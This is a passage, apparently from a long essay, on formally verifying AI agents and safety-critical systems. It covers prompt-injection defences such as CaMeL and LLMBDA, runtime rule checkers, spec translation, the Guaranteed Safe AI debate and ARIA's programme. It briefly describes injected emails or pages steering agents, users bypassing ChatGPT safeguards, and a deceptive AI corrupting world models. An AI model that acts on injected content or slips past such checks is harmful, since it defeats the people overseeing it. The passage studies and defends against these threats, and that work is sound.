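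CaMeL also lacks a proof that its tracking is complete. Its designers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for later work, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the restricted version of Python that the planning model writes programs in. Features such as exceptions make it hard to predict where data can flow, and a small language designed for security would be easier to analyse.

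Garby and colleagues designed such a language, LLMBDA, and proved a theorem about every program in it. Roughly, and leaving aside runs that never finish, if t is the trusted data, u and u′ are any two versions of the untrusted data, and r is a result labelled as trusted, then

P(r | t, u) = P(r | t, u′).

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the theorem is about probabilities, and it means that changing an email or a web page cannot change how likely any trusted result is. Sometimes a program has to make an exception, for example when a user has confirmed an account number. LLMBDA has a command for this, so a reviewer can find every exception by searching for it. An exception about trust leaves the guarantee about secrets intact. The Lean proofs cover the interpreter that actually calls the language model, which Garby and colleagues believe is a first.

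They also built an agent in LLMBDA and tested it on the banking tasks with its checks always on. It did about as well as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. These results cover only one set of tasks and attacks. The theorem covers all attacks, provided that people label the data sources correctly and choose a sensible policy.

Even a recorded failure can be misleading. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested TACIT, a system that tracks data with a type checker and doesn't need two separate models. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, with one recorded failure. In that run, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but also quoted reviews that mentioned another hotel, and the benchmark counts any mention of that hotel as a successful attack.

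### Rules checked at each step

Many developers would rather add rules to an existing agent than rebuild it in a new language. AgentSpec is a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example:

- *Trigger:* the agent is about to delete a file.
- *Condition:* the file is outside the project folder.
- *Response:* block the deletion.

Ordinary code checks the rule just before the agent acts, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that one such system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions by simulated robots and similar agents. Each rule took milliseconds to check. These are test results, and they depend on which dangers the rule writers thought of.

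VeriGuard, from Google, adds a proof. For the same rule, a language model would write a function that allows or blocks deletions, and a contract stating that any file the function allows to be deleted is inside the project folder. Before the agent starts work, a verifier proves that the function meets the contract for every possible file. A function that checked only the first file in a list would fail at this stage. While the agent works, the function filters its actions. The proof does not show that files in the project folder are safe to delete.

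Other rules govern the sequence of actions, such as requiring an agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an order. Agent-C gives these rules to a logical solver, which guides the model as it writes each tool call. If a call would break a rule, the model has to produce a different one. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance on airline and retail tasks from 83.7% to 100%. Utility also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the agent was led to a permitted call where other systems would only have blocked the forbidden one.

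AgentProof checks an agent's workflow before anyone runs it. In a sample of 18 workflows, it found that 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. It can check a workflow graph of 5,000 nodes in under a second. But the developer has to define the graph in advance, and many agents plan as they go.

Amazon already sells checks of this kind. Its open-source language Cedar expresses rules about who may do what, and Amazon's engineers have proved properties of the language in Lean, for instance that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. In December 2025 Amazon announced a feature of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, that checks each tool call against Cedar rules before allowing it. A rule might allow refunds only below $500. Because Cedar rules translate exactly into logic, a solver can also check whether a revised set of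 rules permits anything the old set forbade. The announcement doesn't show how many customers use the feature or how much harm it prevents, and the survey doesn't cover Cedar.

Every checker of this kind has to balance the risk of refusing valid actions against the risk of admitting wrong ones. A checker that refuses everything is safe but useless, so *Look Before You Leap* (2026) scores checkers on both the share of actions that are admitted and correct and the share of admitted actions that do not silently go wrong. An operator would set a minimum for the second share and then maximize the first. For a text-search command, the checker confirms that the program is installed, that the command is well formed, and that the program accepts each option. It sometimes refuses a valid command, and the agent then has to try again, but a silent mistake may be impossible to undo.

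### Turning plain language into rules

Most people who know what an agent should do cannot write formal rules, so researchers have tried using language models to translate for them. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept the original meaning.

Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on translating descriptions of simple planning tasks into PDDL, a standard language for specifying a task's objects, starting state and goal. A conventional planner can then find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The tasks involved stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and robots painting floor tiles.

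Suppose block 1 is on the table, block 2 is on block 3, and the user wants each tower turned upside down. A correct goal includes "block 3 is on block 2". If a model writes only "block 1 is on the table", the goal is valid PDDL, but it is already true, so the planner solves it by doing nothing. To catch such mistakes, Zuo and colleagues turned each translation into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implies, and checked whether renaming the objects could make the graph match the graph of a correct translation.

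GPT-4o, without special training, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time. A planner could solve 94.4% of its translations, but only 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on such tasks. The range of 24.8% to 34.2% therefore consists of two scores for two models from 2024. Many of the errors were also less serious than misunderstanding the task. The models often declared object types, which many versions of these puzzles use but the benchmark's did not, and scores rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

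Newer models do far better. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 of the same benchmark's problems, and it scored 79.7% without any help. The highest possible score was 80.7%, because in 58 of the problems the description did not match the supposedly correct answer. Sonnet therefore got 239 of the 242 answerable problems right, or about 99%. Half of the benchmark's floor-tile problems, thousands in total, have this mismatch, although the benchmark was built to measure faulty specifications.

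This doesn't mean translation is solved. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen it in training, and its three toy worlds are much simpler than most workplaces. When Vaccarino and colleagues gave Sonnet a harder set of constraint problems, its translations led to the right answer only 40.4% of the time. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that translations often passed every automatic check, including a review by a language model, but still differed from the reference version. The difference was largest for tasks involving time and quantities. Some of these differences may be harmless, because for many tasks the comparison covered only how the two versions were written, not whether they meant the same thing.

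Asking a model to review its own translation can make the translation worse. In Vaccarino and colleagues' experiments, such reviews spoiled 11.8% of correct translations. They got better results by using fixed checks, such as whether the translation has the same number of objects as the text, and accepting a correction only if it reduced the number of faults found. This method spoiled 1.3% of correct translations and raised Sonnet's score on the constraint problems to 57.1%. But a translation that leaves out a condition usually runs without any visible fault, so the checks miss it. This is the most worrying kind of error for safety rules, because leaving out a condition removes a prohibition.

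All these experiments translated tasks and puzzles. Safety rules usually prohibit certain events or require events to happen in a certain order, and researchers often write them in temporal logic. According to Dantas and colleagues, models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but no study has shown them getting the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

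### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

The survey also cites *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which reports that even when a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings were both completed and free of violations. The study's details change how to interpret the 5% figure.

Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, while another language model played the customer. They tested each model alone, with a planning stage and a general checker, and with a checker that also had the company's rules. A script then searched the records for three kinds of violation: acting before confirming the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's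 agreement, and using an identifier, such as a customer number, that the agent had not obtained from the system. A completed task counted as unsafe if it had at least one violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, checker with rules | Completed safely, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
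| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Almost no tasks were completed safely even without a checker, and adding one made little difference. Dantas and colleagues report that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the share of tasks completed safely), but the share never falls in this table. The checker failed to make these agents safe, but the data don't show that it stopped agents that would otherwise have been safe.

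The checker was also the same small model as the agent, instructed to look for violations, rather than a formal rule. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. The 94% is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Sah and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of unsafe proposals and in another as a share of runs. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with the results of their script, which found a violation in nearly every retail task that this model completed with the checker on. The checker and the script were probably catching different things. Most of the retail violations involved identifiers that the agent had made up, and Sah and colleagues note that a model reading text has trouble telling where an identifier came from.

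They suggest having ordinary code reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier result from the system. This is a good candidate for proof because it is a precise rule about where data came from, which CaMeL's labels record. But the rule would not help an agent decide what to do next. After a rejection, these agents completed the task about a fifth of the time at best, and hardly ever in the hardest retail cases.

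Agent-C's results suggest that the gap can be avoided, since GPT-5 became both more compliant and more useful when the system helped it find a permitted action. The two studies used different models and rules, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the method rather than from a more capable model. The survey cites another benchmark, covering web, mobile and robot tasks, on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety constraints.

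Dantas and colleagues are cautious about these numbers. They graded the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine, and gave seven of them the lowest grade, "Very Low". These seven include the translation figures, the result about blocked actions, and the 100% compliance reported for Agent-C and AgentSpec. Claims usually received this grade because they rest on one or two studies in a narrow setting, and it means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Sonnet's score already shows such a difference for translation. The survey is also incomplete, because its first search missed ten eligible studies that Dantas and colleagues found when they repeated it in September 2026.

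### Agents and the seven conditions

These systems get a *closed world* and *complete mediation* the same way seL4 does, except that each PocketFlow operator must make sure nothing bypasses the interface. *Defined semantics* and *tractable state* are easy to get because the proofs are about ordinary code with few kinds of action.

Only some rules have a *stable specification*. People can agree on what "inside this folder" or "refunds below $500" means, and neither definition will change much. Nobody has a formula for "what the user would have wanted", and CaMeL's difficulty with the builder's invoice shows that a precise rule can be a poor substitute for the user's wishes.

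Refusing an action is a *safe fallback state* only if the agent can stop at that point without harm. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight, and the checker then blocks the replacement because it costs too much. The customer is left without a flight, even though every action the agent took obeyed the rules. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover both actions together, for example by requiring the agent to secure the new booking before it cancels the old one.

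Writing the proofs takes little computation, and the effort is easy to justify because one verified framework can serve many agents. Language models wrote the proofs for PocketFlow using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (word fragments) per run. Checking an agent's actions while it works can take more computation. In Sah and colleagues' study, the extra planning and checking by language models multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8, but checking a rule in AgentSpec takes only milliseconds.

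## The proposal for AI with proved safety, and its critics

The proofs about PocketFlow and LLMBDA establish limits on what an agent can do, or what can influence it, but not on what happens in the world afterwards. Some researchers want to prove limits on the harm itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can never give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

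### World model, specification and verifier

Their design puts three components between an AI system and the world.

1. The *world model* describes mathematically what each output of the AI would cause.
2. The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable.
3. The *verifier* tries to prove that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or to prove an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

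An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand or trust the AI. PocketFlow's checks work similarly but need no world model, because a rule such as "read files only in this folder" restricts an action. To apply a rule about consequences, such as "no patient comes to harm", a verifier needs a description of what medicines do to patients.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels of each.

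| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
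| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give what the proposal considers strong guarantees. The model, the specification and the verifier are graded separately, so a rigorous proof can rest on a poor model. PocketFlow would probably rate 9 for its proof and 3 for its specification.

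They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99% over a year of hourly decisions, the model could be wrong only about once in 870,000 steps. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from data.

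Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but errors still accumulate over a year of renewals unless each renewal also corrects the model.

### Is proof the only way?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They want hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it obeys the rules. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Checkers can be very simple, and one for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of code. To stop terrorists from making and releasing a virus, Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs from the AI that designs it, the chips that run the AI, the machine that makes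 the DNA and the drones that spread the virus.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that nothing else will work relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find.

For a fully described computer, this is correct. Either some sequence of steps leads to a forbidden state, or a list of all the reachable states proves that none does, though the list may be far too long to write down. But the argument doesn't apply to a system that includes the outside world. Suppose the axioms for the railway junction leave open whether drivers stop at red signals. Then "No train crosses unlocked points" has no proof, because the axioms also fit a railway where drivers ignore signals.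 Yet every driver on the real railway might stop. The lack of a proof shows only that the axioms don't rule out an accident. That is still a good reason to worry about an adversary who searches for whatever the axioms leave open.

### What a world model for DNA would contain

Both papers use DNA synthesis as an example. In the 2024 version, an AI agent decides whether to make a DNA sequence that a customer has ordered. It must reject sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a poison, and accept useful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the world model in one line, as "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". To support a proof, it would have to cover at least:

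- which molecules the sequence can produce, and in which cells;
- what those molecules do to the cells;
- how the effects vary with people's age, health and immunity;
- whether an infection would spread;
- what the customer will do with the DNA, including joining it to pieces ordered elsewhere.

The last item is not a biological fact at all, since the same sequence might go into a vaccine or a weapon.

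The proposal's supporters have since described two narrower checks. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests one in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier would pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether that pair could let the virus in. If the virus made 10 proteins and the cells had 3,000, this would take 30,000 small models instead of one model of a whole body.

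The check is deliberately cautious, so it would also reject some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. But it doesn't cover poisons or crop diseases, and because it looks at one pair at a time, it could miss viruses that need several proteins to enter a cell, such as herpes simplex. Ammann accepts that the wider defence system built around this check is beyond current capabilities.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a simpler version, in which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof then needs almost no biology, because the machine only compares each order with the list. A list of banned sequences would be more convenient for researchers but much weaker, because there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 bases and a dangerous variant could easily be missing from the list.

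Omohundro writes that "we certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which DNA is safe. But the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, describes an agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays below a set limit. The approved list is a different proposal and much more achievable. It replaces the world model with a board's judgement, which becomes part of the trusted base.

### Dickson's objections

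Ammann's post replies mainly to two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has complete rules for biology or society. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was near the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Misinformation is even harder to model, because nobody knows in advance whose minds the model would have to include.

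Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it is true. A model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which may be enough for a proof. Similarly, engineers using Mobileye's safe-distance formula can assume that the car in front could stop instantly. This requires a longer gap, but their proof no longer depends on the other car's brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring a proof for each possibility.

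This is a good answer where there are few possibilities. But a person who reads a chatbot's message could do almost anything, and a model that allows for every reaction cannot be used to prove any message harmless. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. Ammann's own example of a successful simplified model is the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. It shows that a simple model can be useful, but the simulation has no proved limit on its errors, so it does not show that such a model can support a guarantee.

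Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, so accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve.

Dickson also objects that even perfect rules would need data about the starting conditions. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells. Ammann again replies that a range may be enough, and in engineering it often is. A proof about braking needs the car's maximum speed, not the position of every atom in its tyres. For a new drug, though, the range has to include the most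 vulnerable patient, and it is hard to find out how that patient would react.

His third objection concerns physical devices. A proof describes a design, and the buyer of a DNA machine cannot easily tell whether the factory followed that design, or whether an attacker has altered the machine since. Dickson compares this with the rover that landed on Mars in 2021, whose landing software engineers had checked with a verification tool. The tool looked for faults inside the program and did not show that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

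Supporters propose to use cryptographic signatures to link each proof to a particular device, and to fit the device with sensors that erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that such sensors would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved research problem. They also note that an attacker could disable the device by setting off the sensors. On current evidence, Dickson is right, because tamper detection makes attacks harder but nobody has proved that it always works.

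Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares the world model with what happens and switches to a safer controller if the two differ. Hatfield-Dodds replies that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need a monitor. That is too harsh, because every guarantee in railways or aviation depends on assumptions, and it is sensible to check that they still hold. Such a check would have saved lives when the track circuit failed in Washington.

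### How much the supporters now claim

Dickson reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the proposal aims only for a calculable limit on risk. This reading fits the 2024 paper, which allows for probabilities, better than the 2023 paper, which uses the phrase "provably impossible".

Ammann also limits the approach to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. In Ammann's view, it is unsuitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann thereby concedes much of Dickson's case, which resembles Parnas's argument about missile defence.

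Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing power stations and hospitals would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. This is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it does not provide a way to guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose agent that reads email and talks to customers.

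### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The most likely source of one was the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction and ends in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would protect people from the risks of other AI agents. One group of researchers would develop mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply them to real problems. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applied work.

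Most of this plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the work on training specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training to developing the mathematical tools.

It then cancelled the next round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption had proved false. The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by using AI to verify important software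 and hardware.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. It invited some applicants to build verified components and others to attack them. The attackers' work matters because flaws tend to be in whatever the proof leaves out, as they were in libcrux and WPA2.

The main result on the programme's web page comes from a team working on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now developing products with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but the page doesn't describe a finished system with a calculated limit on harm.

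ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because of Dickson's objections. Still, the new targets are ones that formal methods already suit. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, needs a model of network traffic but not of human bodies or markets. The programme has therefore not yet tested the boldest claim of the 2024 paper, that a world model can support guarantees about powerful AI in open settings.

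### When proof becomes cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would soon write proofs far faster than people can. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version with 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with separate computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

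A computer had checked every step, so nobody had to read 17 million lines to trust the result. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. Readers need to check that statement, the definitions behind it and Lean's small kernel. The proof also needs no assumptions about an environment, because nothing outside mathematics can make the theorem false.

Software is harder because the part that people have to check is longer. The AI-written proofs for Signal have only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but people still have to review about 26,000 trusted lines.

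AI systems have also improved quickly at writing proofs, as measured by benchmarks. Tegmark and Omohundro cite systems that proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Ammann reports a rise from 26% to 63% in a single year on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, though both figures are now old. For code, small models have proved most of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. But all these tests give the AI the statement to prove. Writing the statement is a separate skill, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at it on more than half of the constraint problems described earlier.

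Cheap proof helps most with *recoverable cost*, including the cost of repeating a proof whenever the code changes. If effort grows with the square of the specification's length, a kernel with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need about 1,100 person-years of proof. No company would hire people to do that, but one might pay for agents to do it. Cheap proof also helps with *tractable state*, because agents can search for the invariants that used to take most of an expert's time. Agents can also help with *defined semantics* by writing formal descriptions of processors and programming languages, though a mistake in one of these can invalidate every proof that uses it.

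The other four conditions depend on facts and decisions that a prover cannot supply. For a *closed world*, agents could remove assumptions one at a time and see which proofs fail, as the Octys team did by hand. This would show which assumptions matter, but not whether they are true. For a *stable specification*, AI can find cases where two versions of a rule give different results, but people have to choose between the versions. *Complete mediation* and a *safe fallback state* are system features that engineers have to build before there is anything to prove.

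Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write the world models as well. But no program can reject a false description of a virus or an economy the way Lean rejects a false proof. Experiments can expose some mistakes, and experts can find others by reading the model. Ammann therefore opposes fully automating this work, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could introduce an error that every later proof would depend on. The revised thesis includes research on tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases, so a small team can check what many agents produce.

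## What the successes had in common

We can now test the seven conditions against the cases. A project counts as a success if people use the product and the proved part has not failed.

### Twelve cases side by side

| Case | Closed world | Stable specification | Tractable state | Defined semantics | Complete mediation | Safe fallback state | Recoverable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 train protection (success) | Met: rails confine trains | Met: written requirements | Met: invariants | Met: B | Met: software controls the brakes | Met: stop the train | Met: customer required proof |
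| Main-line interlockings (success) | Partly: drivers vary | Partly: rules differ by railway | Met: invariants | Met: exact translation into logic | Partly: drivers can pass red signals | Met: red signal | Met: automatic checking |
| seL4 (success) | Met: allows any program | Met: written with the kernel | Met: small kernel | Met: restricted C | Met, apart from timing | Missing: hardly needed | Partly: public money |
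| Airbus control programs (success) | Met: listed input ranges | Met: written requirements | Met: restricted code | Met: C | Partly: wind acts too | Missing: must keep flying | Met: proofs replace tests |
| CompCert (success) | Met: input is program text | Met: the C standard | Met: one proof for all programs | Partly: gap in processor description | Partly: unproved front end | Met: stop compiling | Met: reusable |
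| Chapar (bugs outside the proof) | Missing: ignored repeated messages | Met: causal consistency | Met: proof finished | Met: model in logic | Partly: unproved shim layer | Partly: stopping ends the service | Missing: research prototype |
| libcrux (disputed) | Partly: processors differ | Met: published standards | Met: module by module | Partly: translation can mislead | Partly: unproved wrappers | Met: reject the input | Partly: slow proofs skipped |
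| Driving with RSS (partial) | Partly: limits only assumed | Partly: disputed numbers | Met: one vehicle at a time | Partly: not for perception | Partly: depends on sensors | Partly: not on ice | Met: short, reusable proof |
| Camera networks (little proved) | Missing: anything may appear | Missing: no formula for objects | Partly: tiny image changes | Met: once frozen | Missing: others act on the output | Partly: depends on the vehicle | Partly: replaces few tests |
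| VIPER (failure) | Partly: assumed no resets | Partly: left out safety features | Partly: proof unfinished | Partly: one level was a drawing | Met: programs act through instructions | Met: halt | Missing: few buyers |
| VAX security kernel (failure) | Partly: covert channels | Met: written security policy | Partly: design only | Partly: informal link to code | Met, apart from timing | Met: refuse access | Missing: few buyers |
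| SDI software (failure) | Missing: enemy chose the targets | Missing: disputed goals | Missing: no settled design | Partly: ordinary code, unknown sensors | Partly: enemy could jam commands | Missing: holding fire fails | Met: very high stakes |

Some of these marks are judgement calls, such as whether refusing access is a safe fallback for the VAX kernel. But the only condition marked "missing" for any of the five successes is a safe fallback state. For VIPER and the VAX kernel, the only one marked "missing" is recoverable cost.

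### Conditions that engineers can avoid or create

A *safe fallback state* makes a specification easier to write. Railway engineers can require a train to stop in any situation they haven't analysed, while Airbus has to specify what the aircraft should do because it cannot stop in mid-air. Formal assurance can still succeed without a fallback, as it did for Airbus and for seL4, which has a correct response to every call. Having a fallback also doesn't guarantee success, since VIPER could halt safely and still failed.

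*Tractable state* can include a very large number of states. SafeCap's invariants cover about 2^2,000 of them. Some model checkers also handle numbers too large to enumerate, by using formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of visiting each one. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins used such a tool on software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display. The software had five components, the largest with 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. Engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions.

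The kind of calculation a program did affected how hard it was to check more than its size did. The display software had 16,117 basic blocks but used only yes/no values and short lists of options. A flight control component with over 2,000 blocks was much harder to check because it worked on tables of floating-point numbers (the computer's approximation to decimals). The engineers replaced these with integers, which lost some precision. They still found five errors but could no longer prove that none were left.

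Every finished proof must involve tractable state, so these cases cannot be used to test whether it is necessary. They show that engineers can make a system's state tractable by finding invariants, dividing the system into parts or leaving features out.

Engineers can create *defined semantics* too. Collins's engineers drew their designs in Simulink, a commercial modelling tool that had no published formal semantics. Miller's team wrote a translator that gave each diagram an exact meaning in logic. The translator became part of the trusted base, like the tool that translates libcrux from Rust.

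### Guarantees for every input

seL4's guarantee holds whatever a program does at the interface, and Amazon's cloud service takes a similar approach to access rules. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Methods in Industry*, describe Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates these rules into logic and analyses every request they would allow. By late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it were sending solvers more than a billion questions a day. Nobody has to predict what users will request.

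A guarantee for every input is therefore a way to get a *closed world* without describing the world in detail. But something has to keep real inputs within the range the proof covers. In seL4 the memory hardware does this, and at Amazon a program evaluates each request before allowing it. Chapar's model left out repeated messages, but nothing prevented them from occurring, and nothing enforces the braking limits in RSS.

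*Complete mediation* is the usual way to enforce such limits in software. Huang and colleagues describe two systems that illustrate its value. Quark is a research web browser in which about a million lines of unverified code can reach sensitive resources only through a small kernel. Its developers needed to reason about fewer than a thousand lines to prove several security properties, such as that one tab cannot interfere with another. The work took less than a person-year, and the browser loaded popular websites with a 24% overhead. CoCon, a system for managing conference paper submissions, also has a verified kernel, but a bug in the unverified web interface around it made privacy violations possible.

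Some successes lacked complete mediation. Drivers can pass a red signal on a main line, and Airbus's software cannot control the wind. In both cases the engineers proved something narrower than safety, such as SafeCap's signalling principles. Of the 32 systems in Huang and colleagues' survey, 22 relied on unverified code or other unproved elements. So people can prove useful properties of a component without complete mediation, but they need complete mediation to prove what will happen outside that component.

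### Specifications that people agree on

Every success had an agreed specification. This is partly true by definition, because a proof needs a specification. But a proof does not require that people agree on the specification or that it change slowly, and in the successes both were largely true. By contrast, SDI and the camera networks had no specification for the thing that mattered most.

Formal assurance can succeed without agreement on everything. Airbus uses Astrée to prove that programs never divide by zero. Nobody disputes that requirement, and stating it takes no knowledge of the aircraft. Mondex, an electronic cash card from the 1990s, had two main security requirements: that no value is created and that all value is accounted for. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Formal Methods*, report that the design was easy to formalise, but that it was much harder to write an abstract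 specification that captured these requirements and provably corresponded to the design. The proof, 200 pages written by hand, exposed a security flaw in a minor protocol, which the developers corrected. Rigorous testing then found no errors in the formally analysed parts.

Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer comes closest to succeeding without an agreed specification, because customers do not have to write one. The tool lists findings about their access rules, and customers decide what is correct by marking each finding as intended or not intended. But ter Beek and colleagues regard this as a way of refining a formal specification.

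A system can also change quickly if its specification is stable and engineers can repeat the proof with little effort. The developers of Collins's display software eventually checked its properties after every design change. Amazon reruns proofs about its S3 storage service whenever engineers change it, before the ordinary tests. For iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, the first verification run took three hours, but checking a small change took seconds. In these examples the code changed much faster than the properties. Miller advises writing properties that don't depend on a design's internal structure, so that they remain valid when the design changes.

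### Two British chips

Formal development did succeed for the T800, a British processor from the same period as VIPER. The company Inmos began work on it in 1986. The T800 included a unit for floating-point arithmetic, and such units are complicated and take months to test. When Inmos realised how much testing the unit would need, it started a formal development alongside the conventional one.

The formal team translated the published standard for floating-point arithmetic into logic. They tried to prove that an existing software package met the standard, and found errors in rounding and in calculating remainders. Very few test cases would have revealed these errors. After correcting the package, they transformed it step by step into microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip.

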